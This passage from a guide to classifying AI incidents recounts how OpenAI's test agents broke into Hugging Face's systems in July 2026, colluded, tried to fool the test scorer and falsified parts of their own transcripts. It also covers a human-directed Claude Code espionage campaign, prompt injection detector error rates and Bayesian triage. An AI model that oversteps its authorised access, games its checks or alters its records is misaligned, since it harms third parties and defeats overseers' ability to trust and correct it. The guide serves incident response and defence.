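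A hostile instruction from the operator doesn't by itself show that the operator directed the intrusion. A company that tests an agent's hacking skills will tell it to break into a practice target. The investigator has to compare the target in the instruction with the one the agent broke into.

It also helps to check whether the agent could have finished its task by permitted means. If the supplier had removed kettles from its public catalogue, the agent may have kept trying other routes. The responder can then repeat the task in an isolated copy, with a stand-in for the supplier's system and no outside text. If the agent tries another customer's password in 3 of 20 runs, it can do this without an outsider's influence. Twenty runs without such an attempt would not rule out rare overreach.

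### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a large online library of AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The company called the intruder an attacker and reported the incident to law enforcement. It didn't know which model the system used, but it considered two possibilities: a commercially hosted model whose safeguards someone had defeated, or an openly available model without safeguards.

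The agents were OpenAI's own models. The company was testing their hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately switched off, so both possibilities were wrong to assume that somebody hostile was running them. Hugging Face had noticed that the agents' software seemed to come from security research, but criminals can use such software too, so this clue wasn't conclusive.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the evidence then supported |
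| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's responders to a test in which agents were misusing an internal service; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Agents exceeding their scope |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found an unauthorised user and changed settings on the same service | A serious compromise, with the agents as the leading suspects |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems | An intrusion, with no known source |
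| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | An attack by an unknown party |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems | Undetermined |
| 20 July | OpenAI concluded that this activity was probably connected with the intrusion, and told Hugging Face | A malfunction of OpenAI's agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI published its finding | The same |

The dates of OpenAI's discoveries come from the technical report it published on 26 August. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from a conference talk that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Neither company could have classified the event correctly from its own records alone, because Hugging Face had the record of the damage and OpenAI had the record of the task.

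OpenAI's history with these agents supports the third explanation. In May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note for other agents on a shared internal service. Others found such notes and began leaving their own. By late May, some agents had obtained internet access they weren't supposed to have, and an internal team had seen some of these cases. Similar overreach therefore appeared in separate runs, on different tasks, over two months. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

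### Where the instructions came from

OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' records: two from METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

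Each agent's original task was an exercise from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a known weakness in a practice program. Under the instructions, the agent could exploit only that weakness and would fail if it used another route. OpenAI had therefore directed its agents to hack practice programs, but not Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs unintentionally have this problem.

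The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated, and about 700 joined the intrusion. Many received assignments from other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinator. A responder who read only one such agent's transcript could have found a message with instructions and concluded that an outsider had hijacked the agent.

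Tracing the messages back to their senders makes that unlikely. The investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimate that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant traffic. The coordinator was also an OpenAI agent, working on a test exercise. The name on a message is still poor evidence of who sent it, because one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically.

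### What the agents were trying to achieve

In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get solutions to the test. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make it accept a false success.

The investigators had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most showed both. When the tools had to choose one main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

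The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. Within hours the agents had found a general way to produce the answers, and according to Wijk and colleagues, they could have got a perfect score by submitting them. An investigator who asked only what the agents stood to gain from the intrusion would have struggled to find a sensible motive, because the real one depended on this false belief.

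### How far to trust the recorded reasoning

Investigators can read a model's intermediate reasoning if the operator has kept it. The reasoning is better evidence than an explanation the model gives afterwards, because it comes before the act and investigators can compare it with what the agent did next. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra", which is hard to read as confusion about what the task allowed.

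Wijk and colleagues found that agents often described their own or other agents' behaviour as unintended, and found none that took the intrusion to be part of the task. That finding comes from samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, so it doesn't show that all 700 agents recognised the limits. In late July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the models may not have considered the work cheating. That now looks wrong, though the Hugging Face employee it quoted may well be right that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

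The record also has weaknesses that a responder should expect in other cases.

- **Agents had falsified parts of it.** In about 7% of the transcripts, at least one recorded action differed from what the agent had really done. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.
- **Parts were missing.** The transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message channel.
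- **AI tools did most of the reading.** The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the intrusion, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to point out that an agent had given a malicious change to some code a harmless description.
- **Nobody could replay the main model.** After the incident OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. This was sensible containment, but the investigators could only read what the model had done, not test it again.

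OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove confidential material from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The falsified entries are the most serious of these problems for a responder, because an agent that can change its own transcript can make any of the three explanations look right. The remedy is to compare the transcript with records the agent cannot change. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events on its own servers, and responders would need to account for any action that appears in those logs but not in the transcript.

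Responders also shouldn't count on an agent to report other agents. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

### An attack for one company and a malfunction for the other

For Hugging Face, the event was an attack, because somebody or something had deliberately entered its systems without permission, taken credentials and copied private data. Learning the agents' purpose would not have reduced the repair work. The course description for SANS's *SEC536* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't tell leftover test code from real malware. After OpenAI's disclosure, however, Hugging Face could stop looking for a criminal group and ask OpenAI for its records.

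For OpenAI, the incident was a malfunction. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and nothing in the investigators' report suggests that an outsider or a hostile employee was involved. OpenAI needed to change how it trains, confines and monitors its models, because banning an account or resetting a password would not have removed the cause.

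This case is awkward to classify under the two categories Raunak and Cihon proposed for NIST: AI under attack, and misuse or malfunction. The second includes reward hacking, which fairly describes agents trying to fool a scorer. But they define that category as harm "aside from compromise of security properties", and the harm to Hugging Face was such a compromise. They probably meant the security of the AI system that misbehaves. If so, the incident fits the second category for OpenAI's models, but the definition should be explicit about whose security it refers to.

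The first category is also unclear about whether an incident needs an adversary. Its heading refers to "adversarial" compromise, which seems to require one, but its working definition requires only an "occurrence" that jeopardises a system without lawful authority. The intrusion at Hugging Face does not fit the heading if an adversary must be a person, but it meets the definition if the company's data-processing servers count as part of an AI system. The agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, which raises the same difficulty. OpenAI would have had to file one event under both categories.

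Whether a team calls the behaviour a malfunction or an attack also affects when it responds, because NIST's draft counts imminent danger only for attacks. On 27 June OpenAI's agents were already misusing an internal service, but no outside company had been harmed. A team that called this a malfunction could reasonably have waited to respond. It would be safer to count imminent danger whenever an agent gains access it shouldn't have, whatever the suspected cause.

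### When people direct the agent

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a case with human adversaries. According to MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, a group with probable links to China had used Claude Code that September against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

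In both cases, a victim might have seen an automated intruder that worked quickly, collected credentials and moved from system to system. The degree of autonomy would have been a poor way to tell the cases apart. The important difference was that in 2025 people chose the targets and, as TechNadu's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage* reports, oversaw the key points of escalation. The 2025 case was misuse of Anthropic's model, like the state actor's misuse in NIST's examples, and an attack on the organisations whose systems the group entered.

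The hostile operators had misled Claude about the purpose of the work, so its recorded reasoning might have looked innocent. In the OpenAI case, no hostile person was involved, but some of the reasoning looked guilty. A responder who judged human intent from an agent's reasoning could get both cases wrong. The operator's account, prompts and choice of targets are better evidence of what the operator wanted.

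A victim usually can't see those records and depends on the operator to come forward. In June 2026 an AI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal, and the government learned of it only after a delay. Those facts alone fit all three explanations, so the verdict would stay undetermined until the operator supplied the agent's instructions and history. A delay makes classification harder, because the victim may delete its access logs before it knows it needs them. Hugging Face heard from OpenAI four days after its public notice, while its own investigation was still under way.

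### Can a technique describe an act without an adversary?

ATLAS and ATT&CK describe much of what OpenAI's agents did. The agents explored an unfamiliar network, took credentials, moved between systems and carried off data, and ATLAS has a tactic for each of these steps. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the operator, "human or model", made familiar moves with new speed and autonomy. A defender can therefore use the technique entries to decide which logs to search and which credentials to replace without knowing who or what the operator was.

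The wording of the catalogues is less suitable, because MITRE describes every ATLAS tactic as something an adversary is doing. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, which covers the 2025 campaign, follows this pattern by writing that "the adversary used Claude Code" for a given step. This attributes the agent's acts to the people who directed it. There were no such people in the Hugging Face case, so the security company Deepwatch entered "Autonomous OpenAI Evaluation Agent" as the intrusion set, a term analysts normally use for a hostile group's activity.

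A web search in October 2026 found no statement from MITRE on whether its techniques may describe acts with no human adversary behind them. The closest is its fact sheet, which defines ATLAS as a collection of "adversary tactics and techniques" based on real attacks and on demonstrations by red teams, who attack systems to test them. Researchers who demonstrate an attack on a product mean its users no harm, yet ATLAS describes their steps in the same terms as a criminal's. The "adversary" in an exercise is therefore a role, and an AI agent could arguably fill it too. But the researchers in an exercise have chosen to attack, whereas nobody at OpenAI had chosen to attack Hugging Face.

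AEGIS's *ATX-1*, a small project's catalogue of agent behaviour, takes the opposite view. It argues that neither ATT&CK nor ATLAS covers an agent that is itself the source of the threat, and offers separate techniques that assume neither malicious intent nor an outside adversary. This avoids implying that anyone is to blame. But responders seldom know at the start whether there is an adversary, so they would have to choose a catalogue before they had the evidence to tell a malfunction from an attack.

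Part of the disagreement arises because "intent" can mean either wanting to cause harm or acting deliberately. OpenAI said its models had no malicious intent, meaning that they weren't trying to harm Hugging Face. The agents nevertheless sought access over several days, and some noted that nobody had authorised it. A burglar who only wants to read a document has still broken in on purpose. On this argument, the agents' conduct was deliberate enough to count as an attack, even though their aim was to pass a test.

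The argument works for describing what happened to Hugging Face. It is less useful for OpenAI's verdict, because calling the agent the adversary would suggest that OpenAI was only a victim. OpenAI built the model, set the task and ran the test, so it had to find the fault in its own work. That responsibility stays clear if "adversary" in a verdict means a person or an organisation.

Assigning an ATLAS tactic takes more caution than assigning a technique, because a tactic states a purpose. Wijk and colleagues found that some of OpenAI's agents altered their transcripts to deceive the test's scorer, and found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to hide from people. Filing these changes under Defense Evasion would be wrong, because that tactic means escaping AI-enabled security software. The label would be fair for other acts by the same agents, which often did reason about getting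 past automated security checks. A responder can avoid mislabelling the changes by writing that the agent "changed its own activity record, apparently to mislead the scorer", and adding an ATLAS identifier only where the evidence supports the purpose as well as the act.

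## Weighing the evidence and deciding under uncertainty

Clues about an anomaly often conflict. Suppose the shop's chatbot starts giving one business customer wrong answers just after a software release. The timing suggests a malfunction, but a fault that affects only one customer may be a targeted attack. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how to combine such clues into a single estimate.

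### Prior odds, likelihood ratios and posterior odds

*Odds* are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If attacks cause 5% of anomalies like this one and malfunctions cause the rest, the *prior odds* of an attack, before the responder considers any clue, are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053.

A clue's *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the clue is if there was an attack than if there was a malfunction. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the *posterior odds*:

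posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

A ratio above 1 favours an attack, one below 1 favours a malfunction, and one near 1 means the clue does little to distinguish the two.

These figures are illustrative. With three changes a day, as in the earlier change-log example, an attack unrelated to the changes has about a 12% chance of starting within an hour after one. If 60% of malfunctions start that soon after a change, the ratio for the timing is 0.12/0.60 = 0.2. If 40% of attacks but only 10% of malfunctions affect a single customer, the ratio for that clue is 4. The responder then finds a hidden instruction in a document the chatbot retrieved. If 50% of attacks leave such an instruction, but only 1% of malfunctions happen to have one in the retrieved documents, the ratio is 50.

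| Clue added | Likelihood ratio | Odds of an attack | Probability of an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | | 0.053 | 5% |
| Onset just after a release | 0.2 | 0.011 | 1% |
| Only one customer affected | 4 | 0.042 | 4% |
| Hidden instruction in a retrieved document | 50 | 2.1 | 68% |

Finding the hidden instruction still leaves about a one-in-three chance of a malfunction. If a complete search had found no instruction, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.50/0.99, or about 0.5, and the probability of an attack would have fallen from 4% to 2%.

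The responder can measure some of these inputs. To check the 1% figure, staff can search 300 documents that the chatbot retrieved for normal replies and count how many contain hidden instructions. The share of attacks that leave such instructions is harder to measure, but it can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 100 if the 1% figure is right.

The ratio also depends on how much hostile text the system normally reads. An assistant connected to a public inbox may retrieve planted instructions every day without obeying them. If planted instructions turn up in 10% of malfunctions, the ratio falls from 50 to 5 and the final probability from 68% to 17%.

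### When clues overlap or the prior is wrong

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the clues are independent once the cause is known. Suppose the shop had sent the new release to only this customer as a trial. Any bug in the release would then affect only that customer, so the second clue would no longer favour an attack. Its ratio would be 1 instead of 4, and the final probability would be 34%.

Overlap can also make an attack look more certain than it is. Suppose a detector for injected text, with a likelihood ratio of 90, raises an alarm about the document with the hidden instruction. Multiplying the odds by 90 would raise the probability of an attack from 68% to 99.5%. But the detector has reacted to the same sentence the responder has already read, so the alarm adds almost no new evidence. For each new clue, the responder should ask how probable it is given the clues already counted.

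The prior matters just as much.

| Share of such anomalies that attacks cause | Probability after the first two clues | Probability after all three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.8% | 29% |
| 5% | 4% | 68% |
| 20% | 17% | 91% |

The best source for the prior is usually the organisation's own record of solved anomalies, although few organisations have solved many. If two of 60 solved anomalies were attacks, the estimate is 3%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 12%. The record also leaves out any attack that staff mistook for a malfunction.

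### Why most injection alarms are false

A low prior has a larger effect when a detector screens all of a system's traffic. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of which contain an injection. A detector catches 90% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injections | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
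| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless requests.

Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate problem for intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that security researchers still lack a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than the researchers had expected. They would still rather have analysts sift through false alarms than miss an attack. That is reasonable for a few dozen alarms a day, but at two minutes each, 10,000 alarms would take more than 330 hours to review.

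A second detector would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. With the same error rates, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real alarms and only about 100 of the false ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be real. Detectors trained on similar examples will probably share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

The same detector is much more useful on an anomaly that is already suspicious. If injections cause 5% of anomalies of a certain kind, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 90 raises the probability of an injection to 83%. A responder can therefore learn a lot by running the detector on the documents behind a faulty reply, even if nearly all of the detector's alarms on ordinary traffic are false.

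### Measured error rates of current detectors

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on text that AI agents receive from their tools. Liu used two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo (office work, travel, banking and messaging) and τ-bench (customer service for a retailer and an airline). To get outputs that were certainly harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model or attacker. Liu then planted attacks and ran the same calls again. The study also used BIPIA, an older test made of emails, tables and code.

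The first two columns of figures show false alarms at each detector's normal setting. The other three show the share of injections each detector caught when Liu adjusted it to flag 1% of harmless text.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
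| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

None of the fifteen detectors caught 90% of injections on more than one of the three tests, so the one in the million-request example is better than most real ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an alarm from PIGuard has a likelihood ratio of 95 on BIPIA and 2 on AgentDojo. Liu found that PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which probably explains much of the difference. A responder who takes the ratio from a published score may therefore overestimate an alarm's strength many times over.

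Ordinary text triggered some of the false alarms. For example, PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message saying only that a password had been updated. At its normal setting, PIGuard would have interrupted about 60% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks.

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise many in use. Horizon-Labs raised none on 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.9% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. That rate would produce about 9,000 false alarms per million requests. Liu also chose each 1% setting using the same harmless text on which he measured the detector, and he didn't test attackers who adapt to a particular detector. For both reasons, a shop should expect worse results than his.

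Other tests show that a single accuracy score can mislead. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that one detector blocked about a third of harmless prompts on security-related subjects, despite an F1 score above 0.98 out of 1. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. They chose those prompts to be difficult, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms. *LongPIBench* (2026) reports results for nine detectors on long documents. On paper reviews, three detectors flagged practically every document and two flagged practically none, whether or not the documents contained attacks. An alarm from a detector that flags everything has a ratio of 1 and should not change the responder's estimate.

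### Telling attacks from failures in Dutch floodgates

Floodgate operators in the Netherlands similarly have to distinguish attacks from failures. If a sensor reports the wrong water level, a gate may close needlessly and delay cargo ships, or open and cause a flood. Chockalingam and colleagues (2021) built a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, to help operators judge why a sensor is wrong.

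The network has three layers. The top layer contains eight conditions that exist before the problem. Five make an attack more likely: easy physical access, easy network access, no data integrity checks, software inside the sensor, and a lack of updates to that software. Three make a technical failure more likely: poor maintenance, no shielding against electromagnetic interference, and a location exposed to weather, ships or marine growth. The middle layer is the cause, either attack or failure. The bottom layer contains nine observations, such as suspicious network traffic or a sensor that works again after cleaning.

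Historical data on attacks and failures was too sensitive for the researchers to obtain, so they asked experts. Fourteen people with experience of industrial control systems suggested the conditions and observations, and five experts reviewed the resulting diagram. Ten people who had worked on Dutch water infrastructure then estimated the probabilities, and the researchers averaged their estimates with equal weights.

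Eight yes-or-no conditions have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, too many to ask an expert about. The researchers reduced these to nine estimates with a formula called the DeMorgan model, which assumes that each condition acts independently:

P(attack) = [1 − (1 − v₀)(1 − v₁)…(1 − v₅)] × (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃)

Here each of v₁ to v₅ is the probability that one attack-favouring condition alone would make an attack the cause, and v₀ covers unlisted attack conditions. Each of d₁ to d₃ is the probability that one failure-favouring condition would make a failure the cause instead. Absent conditions drop out of the formula.

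| Failure-favouring conditions present, along with all five that favour an attack | Probability of an attack |
| --- | --- |
| None | 97% |
| No shielding | 38% |
| Poor maintenance | 24% |
| Poor maintenance and an exposed location | 6% |
| All three | 2% |

The 97% looks too high. It is based only on the sensor's circumstances, before any test, yet Chockalingam and colleagues treat failure as the default because failures are more frequent. The formula has a term for unlisted causes of an attack but none for unlisted causes of a failure. If a well-maintained sensor breaks for a reason nobody thought of, it will therefore look as if it was probably attacked.

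The researchers had no real floodgate or test installation, so they tried the network on two invented scenarios. It rated a failure as more likely when the sensor was hard to reach, badly maintained and covered in marine growth, and worked after cleaning. In the other scenario, the sensor was well maintained but easy to reach, and a second sensor was also wrong, so an attack came out as more likely. These results show that the network reproduces what its experts would expect, but they don't show how often it would be right. The researchers say it is still an open question how much confidence an operator should place in such an analysis.

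The structure would suit an AI system. Before an incident, a shop can record whether outsiders can add text to its help pages and whether updates go live without testing. Afterwards, it can enter the results of its tests. The shop would have to add misuse and mixed causes to the structure, and it couldn't reuse the Dutch probabilities. The same clue may even favour the opposite explanation. Two separate water sensors seldom break at once, so a wrong reading from both suggests an attack, but two copies of a chatbot usually share a model and system prompt, so an ordinary bug would affect both.

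### What proportion of real anomalies are attacks

It would be a serious mistake to use the share of intentional incidents in a public database as the prior probability of an attack. The AI Incident Database, a collection of reports about harm involving AI, displays intent codes for 988 incidents, of which 416 (42%) are coded as intentional, 560 as unintentional and 12 as other.

"Intentional" in this coding means that the outcome was an expected result of pursuing some goal. It therefore includes misuse, such as fraud committed with a working image generator. The malicious actors and misuse category accounts for 283 of the incidents, and privacy and security for only 76. Those 76 can include models that leak personal data without any attacker, and some attacks on AI systems may appear under other headings, such as toxic content.

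The coding is also uncertain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a check of language models that classify incidents from the same database. On questions of cause, each of the eight models agreed with the experts' joint answers more often than the two experts initially agreed with each other. But the check covered only ten incidents, and it combined intent with two other questions. One of these was whether the harm came before or after deployment, which is usually easy to answer because almost all recorded incidents happen after deployment.

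A larger problem is that an incident gets into a database only if somebody notices the anomaly, connects it with an AI system and makes it public. Suppose companies experience 9,500 malfunctions and 500 attacks, so attacks make up 5% of incidents. If 1% of the malfunctions and 10% of the attacks become public, the database will contain 95 malfunctions and 50 attacks, and attacks will appear to make up 34%. Attacks could also be underrepresented, because companies may hide them and skilled attackers try to go unnoticed.

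*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out that incident databases rely on media coverage, which favours large companies in the English-speaking world. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI increases reporting, while incidents that have become routine may get less coverage. The cause of an incident is often unclear even in published reports, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable.

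Incident counts also depend on the definition of an incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which uses language models to classify events. The AI Incident Database requires at least an alleged harm or near harm, so it will omit most of the slow replies and odd answers that responders deal with every week.

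The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Image, voice and video generators now account for about half of reported incidents, so much of the rise may come from scams and fakes. The rise is therefore weak evidence that an anomaly in the shop's chatbot has become more likely to be an attack.

### From a probability to a decision

Responders can act before deciding whether an attack is more likely than a malfunction. If they mistake an attack for a malfunction, the intruder may keep their access. The opposite mistake may lead them to lock out colleagues, pay for an investigation and leave the real fault unrepaired. The first mistake often does much more harm, so it can make sense to act on a small probability of an attack.

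Let p be the probability of an attack. An action has a net cost a if the anomaly turns out to be a malfunction, and a net saving b if it turns out to be an attack. The action is worthwhile on average when the expected saving exceeds the expected cost:

p × b > (1 − p) × a

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > a / (a + b)

The amounts below are again illustrative.

| Action | Net cost if it was a malfunction | Net saving if it was an attack | Threshold | Worthwhile at 4%? | Worthwhile at 68%? |
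| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend the account that edited the document | $200 | $19,800 | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Hire outside investigators | $8,000 | $72,000 | 10% | No | Yes |
| Publicly accuse a supplier of the attack | $90,000 | $10,000 | 90% | No | No |

At a 4% probability of attack, the shop should suspend the account even though the anomaly is probably a malfunction. Some containment doesn't depend on that estimate. Hiding a suspect help page stops the wrong replies and saves money whether an outsider or an employee wrote the sentence, which supports Microsoft's advice to contain first. After the first hour, Microsoft recommends broader measures over the rest of the first day and a permanent fix over the following days or weeks. These later measures tend to cost more and be harder to undo, so a higher probability of attack is generally needed to justify them.

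The thresholds also help the shop decide which test to run next. A clue with a ratio of 2 would raise the probability from 4% to only about 8%, still too low to justify hiring investigators. Searching the retrieved documents is more useful, because finding a hidden instruction would raise the probability to 68%. The shop can postpone any test whose possible results would not change what it does.

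Averages are a poor guide when one possible loss would ruin the business. A small shop may sensibly pay for investigators below the 10% threshold, just as people buy insurance that costs more than their expected loss. If an intruder could be copying customer records, each hour of delay adds to the loss and so lowers the threshold for cutting off access.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

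Nobody has measured how often attacks on shop chatbots affect a single customer, so a ratio of 4 is a guess. A critic can fairly say that multiplying several guesses and reporting 68% makes them look like a measurement. An engineer who has seen many failures may also notice things that don't fit into a list of ratios.

But the engineer's judgement also depends on assumptions about how common attacks are and how much each clue matters. Writing these assumptions down lets colleagues challenge them one at a time. It also lets the responder leave out each clue in turn to see which one affects the decision most. A team that repairs the chatbot without looking for an intruder has in effect decided that the probability of an attack is below its threshold for investigating.

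| Clue left out | Probability of an attack |
| --- | --- |
| None | 68% |
| Onset just after a release | 91% |
| Only one customer affected | 34% |
| Hidden instruction | 4% |

With a 10% threshold for hiring investigators, only the hidden instruction changes the decision. Colleagues who disagree about the single customer don't need to settle the disagreement, because the shop should hire the investigators either way. The ratio for the hidden instruction could also fall from 50 to 10 without changing the decision, since the probability would still be 30%.

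This defence works only if the team chooses its ratios honestly. Someone who already believes there was an attack can pick ratios that support that conclusion, so it is better to write them down before looking at the evidence. The team should also test how the result changes if several guesses are wrong at once. If the prior is 1% instead of 5% and the hidden instruction has a ratio of 10, the probability is 7.5% and there is no longer a case for calling in investigators. The responder should then check how often hidden instructions appear in documents the AI used for normal replies, which takes a few hours and replaces the most important guess with a measurement.

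## Recording, reporting and revising the verdict

A verdict of "attack, 68%" is of little use six months later if nobody can tell what evidence supported it. Staff may need the reasoning when the fault comes back, a regulator may ask for it, and another company with the same symptom may want to compare it with its own. Japan's AI Safety Institute counts an organisation as ready for AI incidents only if it can explain afterwards why it judged and acted as it did. The explanation is easiest to write during the investigation, before people forget which possibilities they ruled out.

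### What the record contains

The record below is for an invented version of the free-returns case, in which the false sentence came from an employee's account.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Version | 2, dated 9 October 2026. Version 1 is on file |
| System | The shop's support chatbot and its help pages |
| Symptom | From 14:03 on Tuesday 6 October, 212 of 215 replies about returns said that returns were free. Every region had wrong replies; other subjects looked normal. The fault stopped at 16:20, when staff hid help page 41 from the chatbot |
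| Evidence found | At 14:00 an editor's account added "We accept all returns free of charge" to page 41, from an internet address new to that account. On a test copy, 20 of 20 replies were wrong with the page and none of 20 without it |
| Not found, in records that would have shown it | Other edits from that address; changes to the system prompt |
| No usable records | Password resets, which the shop does not log |
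| Explanations dropped | An update removed the returns policy (the prompt's hash matches the approved version). The provider changed the model (the same model version answers correctly without the page) |
| Explanations kept | An outsider used the editor's account. Or the editor published November's promotion early: she denies it, and the draft has different wording, but she was travelling that day |
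| ATLAS, release 2026.07 | Hypotheses: Valid Accounts (AML.T0012), RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070). Dropped: indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), because the sentence gives the model no instruction. Goal unknown |
| Verdict | Attack, 80%; 60% to 90% under other reasonable assumptions |
| Dissent | One engineer says 50%, because travellers often connect from new addresses |
| What would change it | The editor's hotel confirms the address was its own: probably a malfunction. The address also appears in failed logins to other accounts: attack, above 95% |
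| Next review | 23 October, or at once if the wrong reply returns |

If the shop had written only "attack (AML.T0070)", the case would look settled, even though one call to a hotel could overturn the verdict. It is also important to record why each explanation was ruled out, because those reasons can turn out to be wrong. If an engineer later learns that the provider sometimes changes a model without changing its version name, she can immediately see which conclusion to recheck.

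The record also includes the ATLAS release version, because by January ATLAS may have a more specific replacement for a technique that looked like the best match in October.

Teams should also keep records of alarms where they found no attack. The Coalition for Secure AI's sample playbook for prompt injection logs an incident only if the detector finds one, and otherwise the workflow ends. A missed attack would then leave no entry to reopen, and the team would have no count of ordinary malfunctions to use in estimating how common attacks are.

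### Who decides when the parties disagree

The Coalition for Secure AI gives an example of how to divide the work. An incident commander, who runs the response, is accountable for declaring an incident, taking a model offline and producing the final report. AI engineers carry out the technical investigation and are accountable for it. Legal staff are accountable for what the company tells outsiders.

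Classifying the incident is not on the list, but the commander is the natural person to sign the verdict, since declaring and reporting the incident both depend on it. The engineers who investigate may have written the update that is the main suspected cause, and the example table gives security analysts no role. The coalition tells organisations to adapt the table, and a sensible change would be to have an engineer and a security analyst investigate together.

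The coalition also divides responsibility between *providers*, who build or host models and agents, and *consumers*, who use them or build applications with them. Providers are responsible for the model's robustness and safety training, the security of the servers that run it, and standard safeguards. Consumers are responsible for prompts and context, filtering in their own application, legal compliance and incident detection. The shop is a consumer, so it has to notice faults in a model it can't inspect.

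| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shop's security staff | Logins, network traffic, edits to help pages | Whether a suspicious edit changed the reply |
| The shop's engineers | Prompts, retrieved documents, releases, test replays | The model's weights and the provider's servers |
| The model provider | Weights, training records, server changes, similar complaints from other customers | The shop's edit history and staff accounts |

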